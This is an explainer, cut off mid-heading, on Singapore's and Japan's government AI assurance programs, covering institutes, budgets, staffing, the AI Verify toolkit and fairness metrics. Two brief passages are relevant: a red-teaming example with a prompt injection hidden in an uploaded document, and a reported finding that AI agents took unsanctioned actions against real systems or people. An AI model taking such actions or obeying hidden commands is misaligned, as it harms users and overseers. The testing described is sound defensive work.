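# State programs for AI assurance in Singapore and Japan

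## What AI assurance is and why Singapore and Japan invested in it

AI assurance is the work of testing, documenting and checking an AI system so that people other than its maker have grounds to trust it. Companies do some of it on their own products, and outside firms sell it as a service. The governments of Singapore and Japan also fund assurance, publish guides to it and give away tools for it. In Singapore, most of this work falls to the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its not-for-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. In Japan, the main body is the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI). Both countries depend largely on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and companies in other countries build nearly all of them.

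The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate" how trustworthy an AI system is. Communication matters because a test can't assure others if the developer keeps the results private. In *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026), Singapore's digital minister said assurance has at least three components: technical testing, standards that define what is good enough, and third parties who can attest to the result. Teo drew a comparison with aviation and hospitals, where building trust also took time and outside checks.

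Suppose a bank wants to put a chatbot on its website. It licenses a language model from a developer abroad, connects it to customer accounts and writes instructions for it. Before launch, the bank wants to know whether the chatbot leaks customer data. The developer can't answer because it has never seen the bank's database or instructions. So the bank, or a firm it hires, logs in as a test customer and tries to get other people's balances by asking outright, posing as a branch employee or hiding a command in an uploaded document. Testers call this red teaming. They count the leaks, the bank fixes the causes, and the testers repeat the same attempts. The written record then goes to the board or to a regulator.

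When 300 attempts produce no leak, the bank can rule out, with 95% confidence, only leak rates above about 1%. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, all 300 would still fail about one time in twenty (0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05). A bank that handles 100,000 chats a month needs a far lower limit. Even the 1% limit assumes that the test attempts resemble what real users type, and a thief will look for phrasing that the testers missed.

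Banks commission such tests. Andrews reported in *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives* that Standard Chartered worked with an independent firm to evaluate a generative AI application during a Singapore pilot program. In autumn 2025 the application was still at the pilot stage while the bank incorporated what it had learned.

### Four questions that assurance can answer

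At best, the leak test shows whether one application works in its setting. People often confuse that question with three others: whether the underlying model is dangerous, whether the organisation manages AI well, and whether the tester is competent.

A model that could help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a power company, for example, is dangerous no matter who is using it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer fixes such capabilities in training, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them. It cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which recorded AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people nineteen times across ten evaluation runs. A bank has neither the staff nor the access to look for such capabilities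 or behavior.

An application's setting creates other ways for it to fail. The AI Verify Foundation notes in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* that a clinic tolerates less error than a customer service desk, and that each connection to existing data and software adds a place where things can break. Even if the bank bought the safest model on the market, a badly written database query could still leak balances. The Foundation also observes that much testing work focuses on model safety and neglects finished applications.

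An organisation manages AI through people and procedures. For example, someone has to approve a chatbot, monitor it after launch and have the authority to switch it off. Auditors can check these arrangements against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A bank that meets the standard can still have a chatbot that leaks data, though it may find the leak sooner.

The remaining issue is the tester's competence. Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product, system or organisation meets a standard, while accreditation is a statement that the certifier or tester is competent. In September 2025 the UK government found that no accredited body backed any of the existing certifications in AI assurance skills. It also cited an estimate that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could themselves cause harm. Singapore's response is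 to accredit testers. Teo (2026) announced the scheme in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, saying that companies told to get a proper test naturally ask whom they can trust to do it.

### Small states and middle powers

Singapore's officials describe their country as a small state. Teo (2026), in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*, gave its population as 6 million and said it convenes the Forum of Small States, an informal United Nations group of about 108 members. For IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), which Rwanda's technology ministry helped compile, Singapore asked the forum's members what held them back in AI. They named a lack of money, data and expertise, and home markets too small to give them economies of scale or much influence over how AI develops.

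"Middle power" is a looser term. In diplomacy, it means a country with economic weight, diplomatic reach and the ability to convene others. The World Economic Forum (2026) uses it this way, and Japan is a leading example. Writers on AI often use the term more narrowly. Schwab and colleagues, who concede that scholars contest it, define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how others' models are used. They count a jurisdiction as hosting no frontier developer if, as of 30 July 2026, no developer headquartered there had trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Their twenty cases include Singapore, Japan, Germany, Kenya and the United Kingdom. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) divides the world into "producer states", in practice the United States and China,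 and "dependent states", which are all the others, to varying degrees.

The AI label fits Japan in this one respect only. Japan is a G7 economy, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) credits it with world-class manufacturers, advanced robotics and factory data that others cannot easily copy. It is also developing its own models. Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors, plans a computing cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. But Japan has no frontier developer, and this already affects its cyber defence. The researcher Tasuku Kashiwamura wrote in Japan Today's *Most high-performance AI models have been developed in the United States* that the country relies almost entirely on foreign products for the high-performance AI at the centre of this work.

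A government in this position cannot license or tax the company that builds the model. It can test what arrives.

### Three motives

The clearest official statement of purpose comes from Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府). Its draft slides on strengthening J-AISI, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), give the institute three missions: to spread trustworthy AI products, to shape international standards, and to prevent AI-related threats to life, property and national security. Singapore's minister makes much the same three arguments in speeches.

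Japan's first reason is business adoption. In the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), the government admitted that people in Japan did not yet use AI actively in daily life and work, and that investment lagged behind that of even some smaller economies. It proposed "trustworthy AI" to relieve public anxiety and give Japan a competitive edge. Singapore cannot outspend the biggest spenders, Teo said in May 2026, so it will compete on trust, with safety as part of what it sells. Two days later, Teo promised to help 10,000 enterprises use AI "meaningfully" over three years, according to EDB's *Singapore updates National AI Strategy, partners Google and OpenAI*.

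All this assumes that distrust is a large part of what keeps companies from adopting AI, which may be true. But a firm with no use for a chatbot, or nobody to run one, will not buy one because it passed a test. The Japanese plan also lists poor understanding of what AI does as an obstacle. Teo hedged too, saying only that a trusted ecosystem "may ultimately" attract more than a fast-moving one.

The hope of influencing international rules is sensible because there are many AI principles but few tested methods, so a country that has run many tests has something useful to contribute to standards meetings. Sang Hao Chung of IMDA told Andrews that results from Singapore's testing program feed into future technical standards. Josh Lee of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, added that Singapore could build its own relevance by offering itself as an international testing environment. Teo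 hopes that smaller countries, which may not shape AI individually, can influence norms together. Japan is more ambitious. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office wants the country to lead rule-making and standardisation, and its slides tie J-AISI's standards work directly to the competitiveness of Japanese industry.

Both governments also worry about relying on imported models. Teo warned that countries may come to rely on systems "that they do not control and cannot fully inspect". The Cabinet Office wants Japan to avoid excessive dependence on any one country or company, and wants J-AISI to evaluate frontier models with national security in mind. Importers can also lose access to a model because of a foreign government's decision, as happened in June 2026. According to Brookings, a US export-control directive required the American developer Anthropic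 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

Testing in Tokyo or Singapore could not have kept those models running, because it can find flaws in an imported model but cannot secure the supply. It can still help indirectly. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats dependence as unavoidable and recommends, among other strategies, hedging across AI from different countries. To hedge, a government or a bank needs tests that show which models can replace which.

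Of the three motives, protection had received the least practical support in Japan as of April 2026. The Cabinet Office acknowledged that month that J-AISI was not checking models for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' opinions. Because it lacked staff and money, J-AISI had ended up producing safety guides for companies. Those guides serve the adoption motive well enough, but they do little to help the government judge whether a foreign model is safe to depend on.

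### Three national approaches and the mix Japan wants

The same slides sort the world's approaches to AI safety and security into three types, and then add a fourth for Japan.

| Approach | Countries on the slide | How it works | English motto on the slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-built evaluation | United Kingdom, United States | The government builds its own ability to test models and seeks a technical lead | "Measurement Science and avoiding surprise" |
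| Law and market rules | European Union (France) | The AI Act and market rules set the terms | "Regulatory Enforcement and Update based on Trust" |
| Open tools and a research community | Singapore, Canada, South Korea | Open-source software and researchers lead the way into practical use | "Implementable Guidance and Leveraging the Research Ecosystem" |
| The "Japan model" | Japan | Government and industry create benchmarks together, and the government uses them to evaluate AI and carry out policy | None |

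According to the slide's heading, Japan should take the best parts of all three types. It would adopt the Singaporean type's joint work with companies and research institutes and apply it to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Japan would also adopt the British and American type's evaluation capacity inside the state. It would take least from the European type, with J-AISI giving technical help in drafting soft or hard law where regulation proves necessary.

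This typology describes the world only roughly. The slide puts the United Kingdom beside the United States, but Schwab and colleagues class it as an AI middle power like Japan, so a country evidently does not need its own frontier developer to build a serious state evaluator. They also found that, of the jurisdictions they studied, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models, which leaves the law-based type with one member by that measure. The typology is more useful as a record of the options Japanese planners thought they were choosing between.

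Their choice has since shifted towards law. On 11 November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group discussed a draft that would require providers of AI above a certain capability level to take safety measures and report to the state. The government could issue recommendations, as well as orders that carry penalties. The current AI Act provides only for government investigation, guidance and advice, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). If parliament adopts something like the draft, the European share of the Japanese mix will be much larger than the April slides implied.

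### Timeline, 2019 to October 2026

- 2019: Japan's government adopts principles for a human-centred AI society on 29 March. Singapore publishes its first Model AI Governance Framework the same year, according to the website Singapore: The Improbable Nation.
- 2022: Singapore launches the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, on 1 June, as IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* records. AI Verify, IMDA's first testing toolkit, dates from the same year.
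- 2023: Japan proposes the Hiroshima AI Process, an international framework for advanced AI, at the G7 summit in May. G7 leaders approve the framework in December.
- 2024: Japan sets up J-AISI in February, by J-AISI's own account (2026). Singapore designates the Digital Trust Centre as its AI Safety Institute during the year.
- February 2025: At the Paris AI summit, Singapore announces the Global AI Assurance Pilot and a joint testing report with Japan, as GovInsider reported in *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*.
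- May 2025: Japan's parliament passes the AI Act, and promulgation follows in June.
- 7 July 2025: IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation turn the pilot into an ongoing program, which the OECD's policy database lists as the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).
- 23 December 2025: Japan's cabinet adopts the first AI Basic Plan.
- May 2026: Singapore announces accreditation for outside AI testers on 18 May and presents an updated National AI Strategy on 20 May.
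- July 2026: Japan's government issues the Second AI Basic Plan, with an English version dated 14 July.
- October 2026: The Japanese and South Korean institutes hold their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October, with 30 participants, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*. On 14 October the state research institute NICT and two companies, Preferred Networks and Sakura Internet, announce work on a platform for continuous safety evaluation of generative AI, according to 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026).

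## Institutions, money and staff

Singapore and Japan both housed their AI safety institutes in existing organisations. Singapore designated a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute. Japan put a secretariat inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body, and filled some of its posts with staff on loan. This allowed J-AISI to open in February 2024, two months after Prime Minister Fumio Kishida asked for a Japanese institute, which would have been very little time to pass a law and build a new agency. The arrangement also makes the budgets hard to interpret, because host organisations and those lending staff bear costs that do not appear under the institute's name, and a grant to the host may pay for much besides AI.

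### Singapore's S$50 million for digital trust

Singapore committed the money before it had an institute. In 2021 Teo promised S$50 million over five years for a trusted digital environment. According to the Economic Development Board (EDB), Teo announced on 1 June 2022 that the money would go to a Digital Trust Centre, which IMDA had appointed the university to set up. IMDA and the National Research Foundation, which funds public research, would pay for it. According to the centre, the grant started on 1 October 2022 and the centre opened a month later. Five years of funding from that start date would run to the end of September 2027.

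So the government settled the sum before ChatGPT came out, and for a broader purpose than testing AI. The original plan had four fields:

- identity, meaning ways to verify digital identities and assets with cryptography, biometrics and distributed ledgers
- data sharing
- computation that users can trust
- what the planners called trusted accreditation, meaning ways to test and audit whether digital products and services deserve trust

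Only the last of these four fields is close to AI assurance. Neither EDB nor the Digital Trust Centre says how much of the grant goes to that field. An even split of the S$50 million over five years and four fields would give it S$2.5 million a year, but nothing suggests that the centre splits its money evenly. The true figure could be higher, because the centre became Singapore's AI Safety Institute in 2024 and now lists AI safety among its research subjects. It could also be lower, because the same grant pays for research competitions at universities, engineers who help companies build prototypes, and training, with a target of at least 100 people.

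The centre names this grant as the funding for its work and gives no separate budget for the AI Safety Institute. As far as the public record shows, the centre took on the institute's duties partway through a five-year plan written for other work. This may have added little cost at first, since a university centre already has researchers, computers and a payroll. It becomes a problem if the government wants the institute to test frontier models regularly, because regular testing takes permanent staff and a lot of computing, and the grant has less than a year left.

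Singapore's research centre is only one part of the arrangement. IMDA makes policy and deals with companies, and the AI Verify Foundation manages the testing tools, the sandbox and the accreditation of testers. The S$50 million does not have to cover this work.

Members do part of the Foundation's work. It started in June 2023 with two tiers. IMDA and six companies, including Google, IBM and Microsoft, formed the premier tier, which sets the Foundation's direction, and more than 60 organisations joined as general members. Companies that contribute an engineer's time or a test case add to Singapore's capacity without adding to its budget. The weakness of this arrangement is that some of the firms that help steer the testing tools also sell the models those tools will test. IMDA's ownership of the Foundation is the main check on their influence.

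Singapore also has S$1 billion for public AI research up to 2030, twenty times the Digital Trust Centre's grant. No known share of it goes to assurance, so the total shouldn't be counted as spending on trustworthy AI. Some will presumably pay for research that testers later use, but a grant for a more efficient model or a new professorship doesn't help a bank find out whether its chatbot leaks data.

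### Japan's virtual institute

J-AISI has many supervisors for its size. Its overview, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (1 July 2026), describes it as a government body in which twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part. (The twelve count the National Security Secretariat and the National Cybersecurity Office as one, because both belong to the Cabinet Secretariat.) The participants include the defence, health, farming and transport ministries.

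Two committees give J-AISI directions. A liaison conference of the ministries and related organisations works out government policy on AI safety, with the Cabinet Office as its secretariat. A steering committee then discusses J-AISI's projects. J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, chairs the steering committee. Its members are representatives of the partner institutes and division heads from the ministries. Murakami is also group chief data officer of the insurer SOMPO Holdings.

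The secretariat at IPA does the everyday work. IPA answers to both the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency. It is also one of the five partner institutes. The others are NICT, which researches communications technology; RIKEN, a large general science institute; the National Institute of Informatics (NII); and AIST, which works on industrial technology. The institutes signed a partnership agreement with J-AISI in August 2024, under which they do joint research with it and advise it. They remain separate organisations with their own managers.

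In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), J-AISI describes itself as a "virtual organization". Its people work under different information-management policies and on different systems, and its layers of governance make it hard to respond flexibly and promptly. According to the report, AI products now turn over monthly or quarterly.

If J-AISI wants a RIKEN researcher and an IPA engineer to study test results for a developer's unreleased model, someone must first reconcile their employers' different rules on where they may store such files and who may open them. If the results then raise a policy question, the steering committee meets, possibly followed by the liaison conference, and the developer may have released the model by then.

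J-AISI contrasts this with the United Kingdom, which put its institute inside a ministry so that one organisation decides on both policy and technology. Japan's arrangement has two advantages. A health ministry that sits on the committee is more likely to use a guide to medical AI than one that is only sent a copy, and the five institutes have skills that a new agency of 30 people could not have hired. The drawback is that J-AISI can ask the institutes for help but cannot tell them what to do.

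### Why J-AISI mostly wrote guides

The harshest assessment of J-AISI comes from Japan's own Cabinet Office. In *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, slides from early 2026, it found that the institute lacked the research staff and resources to build evaluation tools or run evaluations itself, while institutes abroad had their own test environments and computing power and examined frontier models before release. The Cabinet Office repeated this assessment almost word for word in April.

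The Cabinet Office also found that the missing expertise existed in Japan, at the partner institutes. J-AISI merely used what they produced and had not become their "command tower" (司令塔), the usual Japanese term for a body that directs others. The Cabinet Office gave two examples. NII built datasets for making the output of Japanese language models safer, and J-AISI supplied them to other countries under its own name. NEC and other contractors built a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful content, and J-AISI also published it under its own name.

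J-AISI's staffing and budget reflect the shortages that the Cabinet Office blamed for its producing only guides. It had 31 staff, including people who held a second post at IPA or RIKEN, and ¥380 million from the supplementary budget (extra spending that parliament approves during the year) for fiscal 2024, which began in April 2024. That is about ¥12 million per person, which might cover salaries and an office, but hardly the computing needed to test frontier models as well.

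The Cabinet Office had reason to exaggerate J-AISI's weaknesses, because in the same slides it argued for a bigger J-AISI and for a share in supervising it. "Only guides" is also too strong, since J-AISI had led joint tests with institutes abroad. But J-AISI's own record mostly supports the criticism. Its report on fiscal 2025 lists nine achievements under evaluation methods and guides. Seven are documents, such as a guide to red teaming, a guidebook on data quality and a leaflet summarising two of the other guides. The other two concern a single software tool.

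One would expect an organisation like this to produce guides, because a small team can write one by reading, consulting the ministries and asking outside experts to comment. To evaluate a frontier model, the same team would need computing power, access to the model and people who know how to make it fail, at the same time.

People who can do J-AISI's technical work are expensive. J-AISI says that Japan and other countries are short of them, and that restrictions on civil servants' pay and conditions make it harder to hire them. In December 2025 the governing Liberal Democratic Party asked that J-AISI be free to pay above civil-service rates. According to the Cabinet Office, METI and IPA were then to revise the pay scales and internal rules to allow high and flexible annual salaries. Without that change, a larger budget would help less than it appears to, because J-AISI would still have to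 hand the technical work to contractors.

In March 2026 the Cabinet Office held hearings with the partner institutes AIST, RIKEN, NICT and NII as part of a wider round of consultations. The main comments it noted included a request for a regular forum where partners could speak candidly. Another participant was concerned that no body existed to discuss Japan's position in international cooperation. In response, the Cabinet Office planned to set up such a forum and to map what each institute already does, so that J-AISI could work on whatever was missing.

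### What ¥8.8 billion buys

The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 allocated ¥8.8 billion to J-AISI's expansion, about 23 times the ¥380 million of the year before. The Cabinet Office planned to transfer the money to METI on 30 January 2026, and METI would pass it to IPA. Under a plan METI (経済産業省) issued the same month, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), IPA receives an operating grant and J-AISI then commissions private companies.

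The Cabinet Office listed what the ¥8.8 billion was for, without saying how much went to each item:

- methods for evaluating AI, mainly for checking the safety of Japanese-language output, which J-AISI would give to companies
- safety guidelines and checking tools for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own
- a contract with AIST for research on the safety of robots that work alongside people, with guidelines and preparation for international standards
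- studies for testing frontier models, agents and robots before release, as a step towards a dedicated test environment

The last item addresses the core of the Cabinet Office's criticism, but it is the most tentative of the four. It funds studies on how to test frontier models in advance, so the ¥8.8 billion is not the price of a working test laboratory. The robotics contract may be useful to Japanese manufacturers but adds little to J-AISI's ability to examine a language model developed in California.

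METI's plan, which runs from January 2026 to March 2027, commits J-AISI to one guide and one risk-evaluation tool for the newest AI systems, three public datasets for training and evaluation, one evaluation program, and a scheme for certifying AI systems. Contractors are to do much of the work, including the datasets, the evaluation program and a survey of certification schemes. These targets are easy to check, but J-AISI could meet them all and still need a contractor to test a new model.

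METI justified the spending as a way to raise private investment in AI, and made that investment the plan's measure of success. Its theory is that companies hold back because nobody in Japan is equipped to respond when an advanced system fails for reasons that are hard to trace. METI set no target for the increase, and investment in AI depends on so many other things that the ministry could hardly tell whether a benchmark had affected it.

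Contractors can start sooner than new recruits, and J-AISI can hire different firms for medical AI and for robots. But if the engineers who understand a benchmark work for another organization, J-AISI has to pay again each time a new model makes the benchmark obsolete. The Cabinet Office seems to have seen this danger, because its first aim for the money was for J-AISI to develop evaluation tools itself. The route METI set out makes that hard unless J-AISI also hires its own engineers at the same time.

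Supplementary budgets don't make hiring easier because they come once, and researchers who leave secure jobs want to know who will pay their salaries in three years. The Cabinet Office therefore planned to look for stable funding, possibly by becoming a joint supervisor of J-AISI's work, which would require a change in the law. The regular budget was far smaller than the supplement. The Cabinet Office's *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について* appears to list a request of ¥680 million in fiscal 2026 for a new item under which J-AISI and related institutions would help make AI agents secure.

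Much of the related money in the same request would go elsewhere than J-AISI. The education and science ministry apparently asked for ¥2.79 billion for research on making generative models transparent and reliable, about four times the J-AISI item. Both items fall under "ensuring the appropriateness of AI", a category that totaled ¥3.6 billion, or about 2% of the ¥188.9 billion that the government requested for AI.

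### From 30 people towards 200

On 19 December 2025, a subcommittee of the Liberal Democratic Party called for J-AISI to have 60 staff as a first step, with the British institute as the benchmark. The same day, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200, on a par with Britain, and to bring in people from every ministry as well as from industry and academia. J-AISI published a recruitment and secondment guide a week later.

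The Cabinet Office's roadmap of April 2026 is more cautious. It projects 60 J-AISI staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, and gives no date for reaching 200. Even 100 would mean tripling the staff in three years, in a field where J-AISI says it struggles to hire.

Secondment was to fill part of the gap. A secondee is an employee whom one organisation lends to another. From mid-February 2026 the Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend J-AISI a provisional total of 13 officials for one or two years each, starting between April and July. Most would be of middle rank. It wanted them for the following work:

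| Work | Secondees |
|---|---|
| Guidelines for fields such as health, robotics, finance and education; data quality; certification | 5 |
| Management, including accounts, contracts, hiring and dealings with companies | 3 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Cooperation with institutes abroad | 1 |
| A survey of how people use AI, including improper uses | 1 |

If all 13 came and nobody left, J-AISI would have 44 people, 16 short of 60. The plan makes some sense, because J-AISI suddenly had a large budget to spend through contracts, and officials know how to write contracts and whom to call in their own ministries. J-AISI was recruiting directly for the technical posts, with a preference for researchers.

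The weak point is that the secondments are short. An official who arrives in July 2026 for a year leaves in July 2027, probably soon after learning how the evaluations work. The government partly intended this, since the party's proposal treats secondment as a way to train AI specialists for every ministry. This helps the ministries, but J-AISI has to keep training newcomers.

There is no public sign that J-AISI had reached 60 people by late 2026. The last known headcount, which J-AISI gave for March, is about 30 full-time and part-time staff combined. In March it had six teams, averaging about five people each, for strategy, frameworks, technology, security, standards and the use of AI. By July, according to the J-AISI overview, it had reorganised into three groups, for strategic planning, evaluation research and safety verification. Two of the three groups are named after the work that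 the Cabinet Office said J-AISI could not do.

On 10 July Takaichi again promised to strengthen J-AISI. The prime minister's office (首相官邸) record *人工知能戦略本部* (2026) states the purpose as enabling the government to evaluate high-performance AI. Takaichi gave no new number. If parliament passes something like the November draft law, the government will need more evaluators, because it will have to judge whether providers' safety measures are good enough.

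### Why the figures resist comparison

At face value, Japan outspends Singapore by a wide margin. S$50 million is about US$40 million at early-2026 exchange rates, while ¥8.8 billion is close to US$60 million at the Cabinet Office's rate of ¥150 to the dollar. Singapore's money must also last five years, whereas METI's timetable for its part of the Japanese money covers only 15 months.

But the two sums pay for different things. Singapore's covers digital identity and data sharing, which have little to do with AI assurance, and Japan's includes the robot research at AIST. Both sums also leave out some assurance work, done by IMDA's own staff and the companies in the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore, and by NII and NICT in Japan. Nobody has published what each country spends in a year on testing AI and checking the testers. The available totals show only that Japan greatly increased its funding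 in fiscal 2025 and that Singapore's known grant did not change when its centre took on the role of a safety institute.

Comparisons with Britain and the United States have the same problem. The Cabinet Office compared J-AISI's ¥380 million with an initial British budget of £100 million (about ¥20 billion) and a 2024 American budget of $10 million (about ¥1.5 billion). The British figure is start-up funding, while the other two cover single years. Using the ¥8.8 billion figure for Japan would make its budget nearly six times the American one, but that would not mean J-AISI is six times as capable.

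Official sources disagree even about headcounts. In April 2026 the Cabinet Office put the staff of the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at about 30, a figure it dated to 2024. A week earlier, J-AISI had put it at about 60. In September, *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026), an article in the South Korean business daily Edaily (이데일리), gave 34.

| Institute | Cabinet Office, April 2026 | J-AISI, March 2026 | Edaily, September 2026 |
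|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 31, including people with a second post | About 30, full-time and part-time | Not in the headline |
| United Kingdom | About 200 or more, of whom 90 are specialists | About 200 | 200 |
| United States | About 30, with a target of 80 (2024 data) | About 60 | 34 |
| South Korea | Not listed | Not listed | 6 |

CAISI may have grown and then shrunk, or the three sources may have counted different people. Edaily's headline is about evaluation staff, and its figure for South Korea covers only those who do technical evaluations. J-AISI gave a total for the whole institute. Including contractors, part-timers and staff on loan from other parts of the same agency can easily double a count. Until it is clear whom each source counted, the American figure is best treated as somewhere between 30 and 60.

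The British number matters more because Japan has made it a target. By the Cabinet Office's count, about 90 of the 200 or more people at the British institute are specialists. If J-AISI grew to 200 with the same share of specialists, it would need close to 90, three times its entire staff in March 2026. It could reach 200 much sooner by borrowing officials, but it would then be less able to test models than the British institute.

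## How Singapore's testing toolkits work

Singapore offers companies two free pieces of testing software and two written guides, all of them voluntary. AI Verify, released in 2022, tests conventional AI, such as a model that scores loan applications. Project Moonshot tests large language models (LLMs) and the applications companies build on them. The guides, which IMDA calls starter kits, explain how to plan tests and read the results. IMDA published one for LLM applications in January 2026 and one for AI agents in October.

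### AI Verify's eleven principles

IMDA launched AI Verify as a trial version on 25 May 2022 and released its source code on 7 June 2023. The framework covers eleven principles and combines process checks, in which a company documents how it manages a system, with technical tests, in which software runs data through the model and measures the output. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* gives the number of process checks for each principle, and the foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists technical tests for only three.

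| Principle | Process checks | Technical tests in the toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15 | No |
| Explainability | 1 | Yes |
| Reproducibility | 10 | No |
| Safety | 17 | No |
| Security | 14 | No |
| Robustness | 10 | Yes |
| Fairness | 6 | Yes |
| Data governance | 4 | No |
| Accountability | 14 | No |
| Human agency and oversight | 9 | No |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 6 | No |

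These checks add up to 106, while the toolkit's documentation gives a total of 85. The Foundation expanded the framework in May 2025 to cover generative AI, which probably explains the difference. Safety has the most process checks of any principle but no technical test.

A process check pairs an action the company should take with evidence that the company took it. Under transparency, for example, a company should tell people the purpose and limits of its AI system. One check is that the company has an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. Under reproducibility, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Crosswalk Combined with Description from AI Verify Process Checklist* (2024), a company should verify the quality of its data, including how well the values match what they describe.

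A policy document is weak evidence because it doesn't show whether anyone follows the policy. A bank could pass the transparency check with a document that its chatbot team has never opened. The software can't detect this, though an auditor who interviews the team might.

The technical tests require more from the company, which uploads the model as a file, along with test data and the correct answers. The toolkit treats the model as a black box, feeding it data and examining its predictions without looking at its inner workings. It accepts image models and tabular models, which work on rows and columns of data. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) specifies supervised learning models, which learn from examples with known answers.

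For explainability, the toolkit estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. It might show that income drove most loan decisions and that age mattered more than the bank expected. For robustness, it alters the data, for instance by blurring photographs, and compares the model's accuracy before and after. For fairness, it compares the model's errors across groups of people.

The AI Verify Foundation's *How it works* explains that the user first picks the charts and summaries to include in the report, and this choice determines which tests and checks the toolkit requires. Ready-made templates cover the standard framework. The foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* adds that only unmodified reports from the toolkit count as AI Verify reports, so a company can't change a bad number and still call the result an AI Verify report.

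A bigger limit for a country that imports its frontier models is that AI Verify's technical tests need the model file. A bank that rents a language model from an American developer sends it text over the internet and never holds the file, so the bank can't run these tests on the kind of system that Singapore worries most about depending on. It can still complete AI Verify's process checks, which have also applied to generative AI since 2025, but it needs Moonshot to test the model.

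### What a fairness test can and cannot settle

Suppose a bank tests a loan model on 100 applicants from Group A and 100 from Group B. The model approves 60 in Group A and 45 in Group B. The approval rates differ by 15 percentage points, and their ratio, which statisticians call disparate impact, is 45/60, or 0.75.

Whether 0.75 is acceptable depends on facts the ratio leaves out, including who would have repaid. The table shows two scenarios in which everyone the model approves would repay.

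| | Unequal repayment: 60 in A and 45 in B would repay | Equal repayment: 60 in each group would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates, A and B | 60% and 45% | 60% and 45% |
| Ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Good borrowers whom the model approves (true positive rate) | 100% and 100% | 100% and 75% |
| Approved applicants who repay (positive predictive value) | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |

The ratio is 0.75 whether or not the two groups repay at the same rate. If their rates differ, the model makes no mistakes. If their rates are the same, it turns away 15 people in Group B who would have repaid, but nobody in Group A who would have.

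The bank could require equal approval rates, but because repayment rates differ, it would then have to approve 15 more people in Group B, all of whom would default. It would wrongly approve 15 of the 55 people in Group B who would default (27%) and none of the 40 in Group A, so the error rates would be unequal. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) cites a theorem that a system can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once.

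Repayment figures alone can't show whether the lending decisions are fair. Group B may repay less often because employers or earlier lenders treated its members badly, and IMDA concedes that someone must still judge whether the "correct" outcomes were themselves fair. A real bank also doesn't know whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

The gap could also partly reflect chance. With 100 applicants per group, its standard error is the square root of (0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100), or about 7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 29 points. The bank would need a larger sample to tell whether the true gap is trivial or large.

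AI Verify's documentation lists the fairness metrics without pass marks, and IMDA holds that each organisation must set its own. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.80 may indicate bias and calls for a closer look. The loan model would fall short, but three more approvals in Group B, a change too small to matter, would bring it to exactly 0.80. The rule comes from hiring, and a ratio below 0.80 triggers an investigation without deciding the result.

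AI Verify includes a decision tree to help the bank choose a fairness metric. The choice depends on which kind of error the bank most wants to avoid and whether a person will review the model's recommendations. IMDA counts ten metrics in the toolkit's fairness test, but the toolkit's feature list has eight. The list omits disparate impact and a simple count of approvals, the two metrics that can be calculated without knowing the correct answers.

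These questions are sensible, but the answers can lead to a metric that hides the problem. For a hiring tool that should not miss good candidates, IMDA suggests comparing true positive rates if a human reviews the recommendations. If nobody reviews them and the company wants its approvals to be reliable, IMDA suggests comparing positive predictive values. A bank that followed this advice in good faith for a fully automated lending model in the equal-repayment world would find a positive predictive value of 100% for both groups. Its fairness chart would look perfect but would not show the 15 good borrowers whom the model rejected.

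### How Project Moonshot scores a language model

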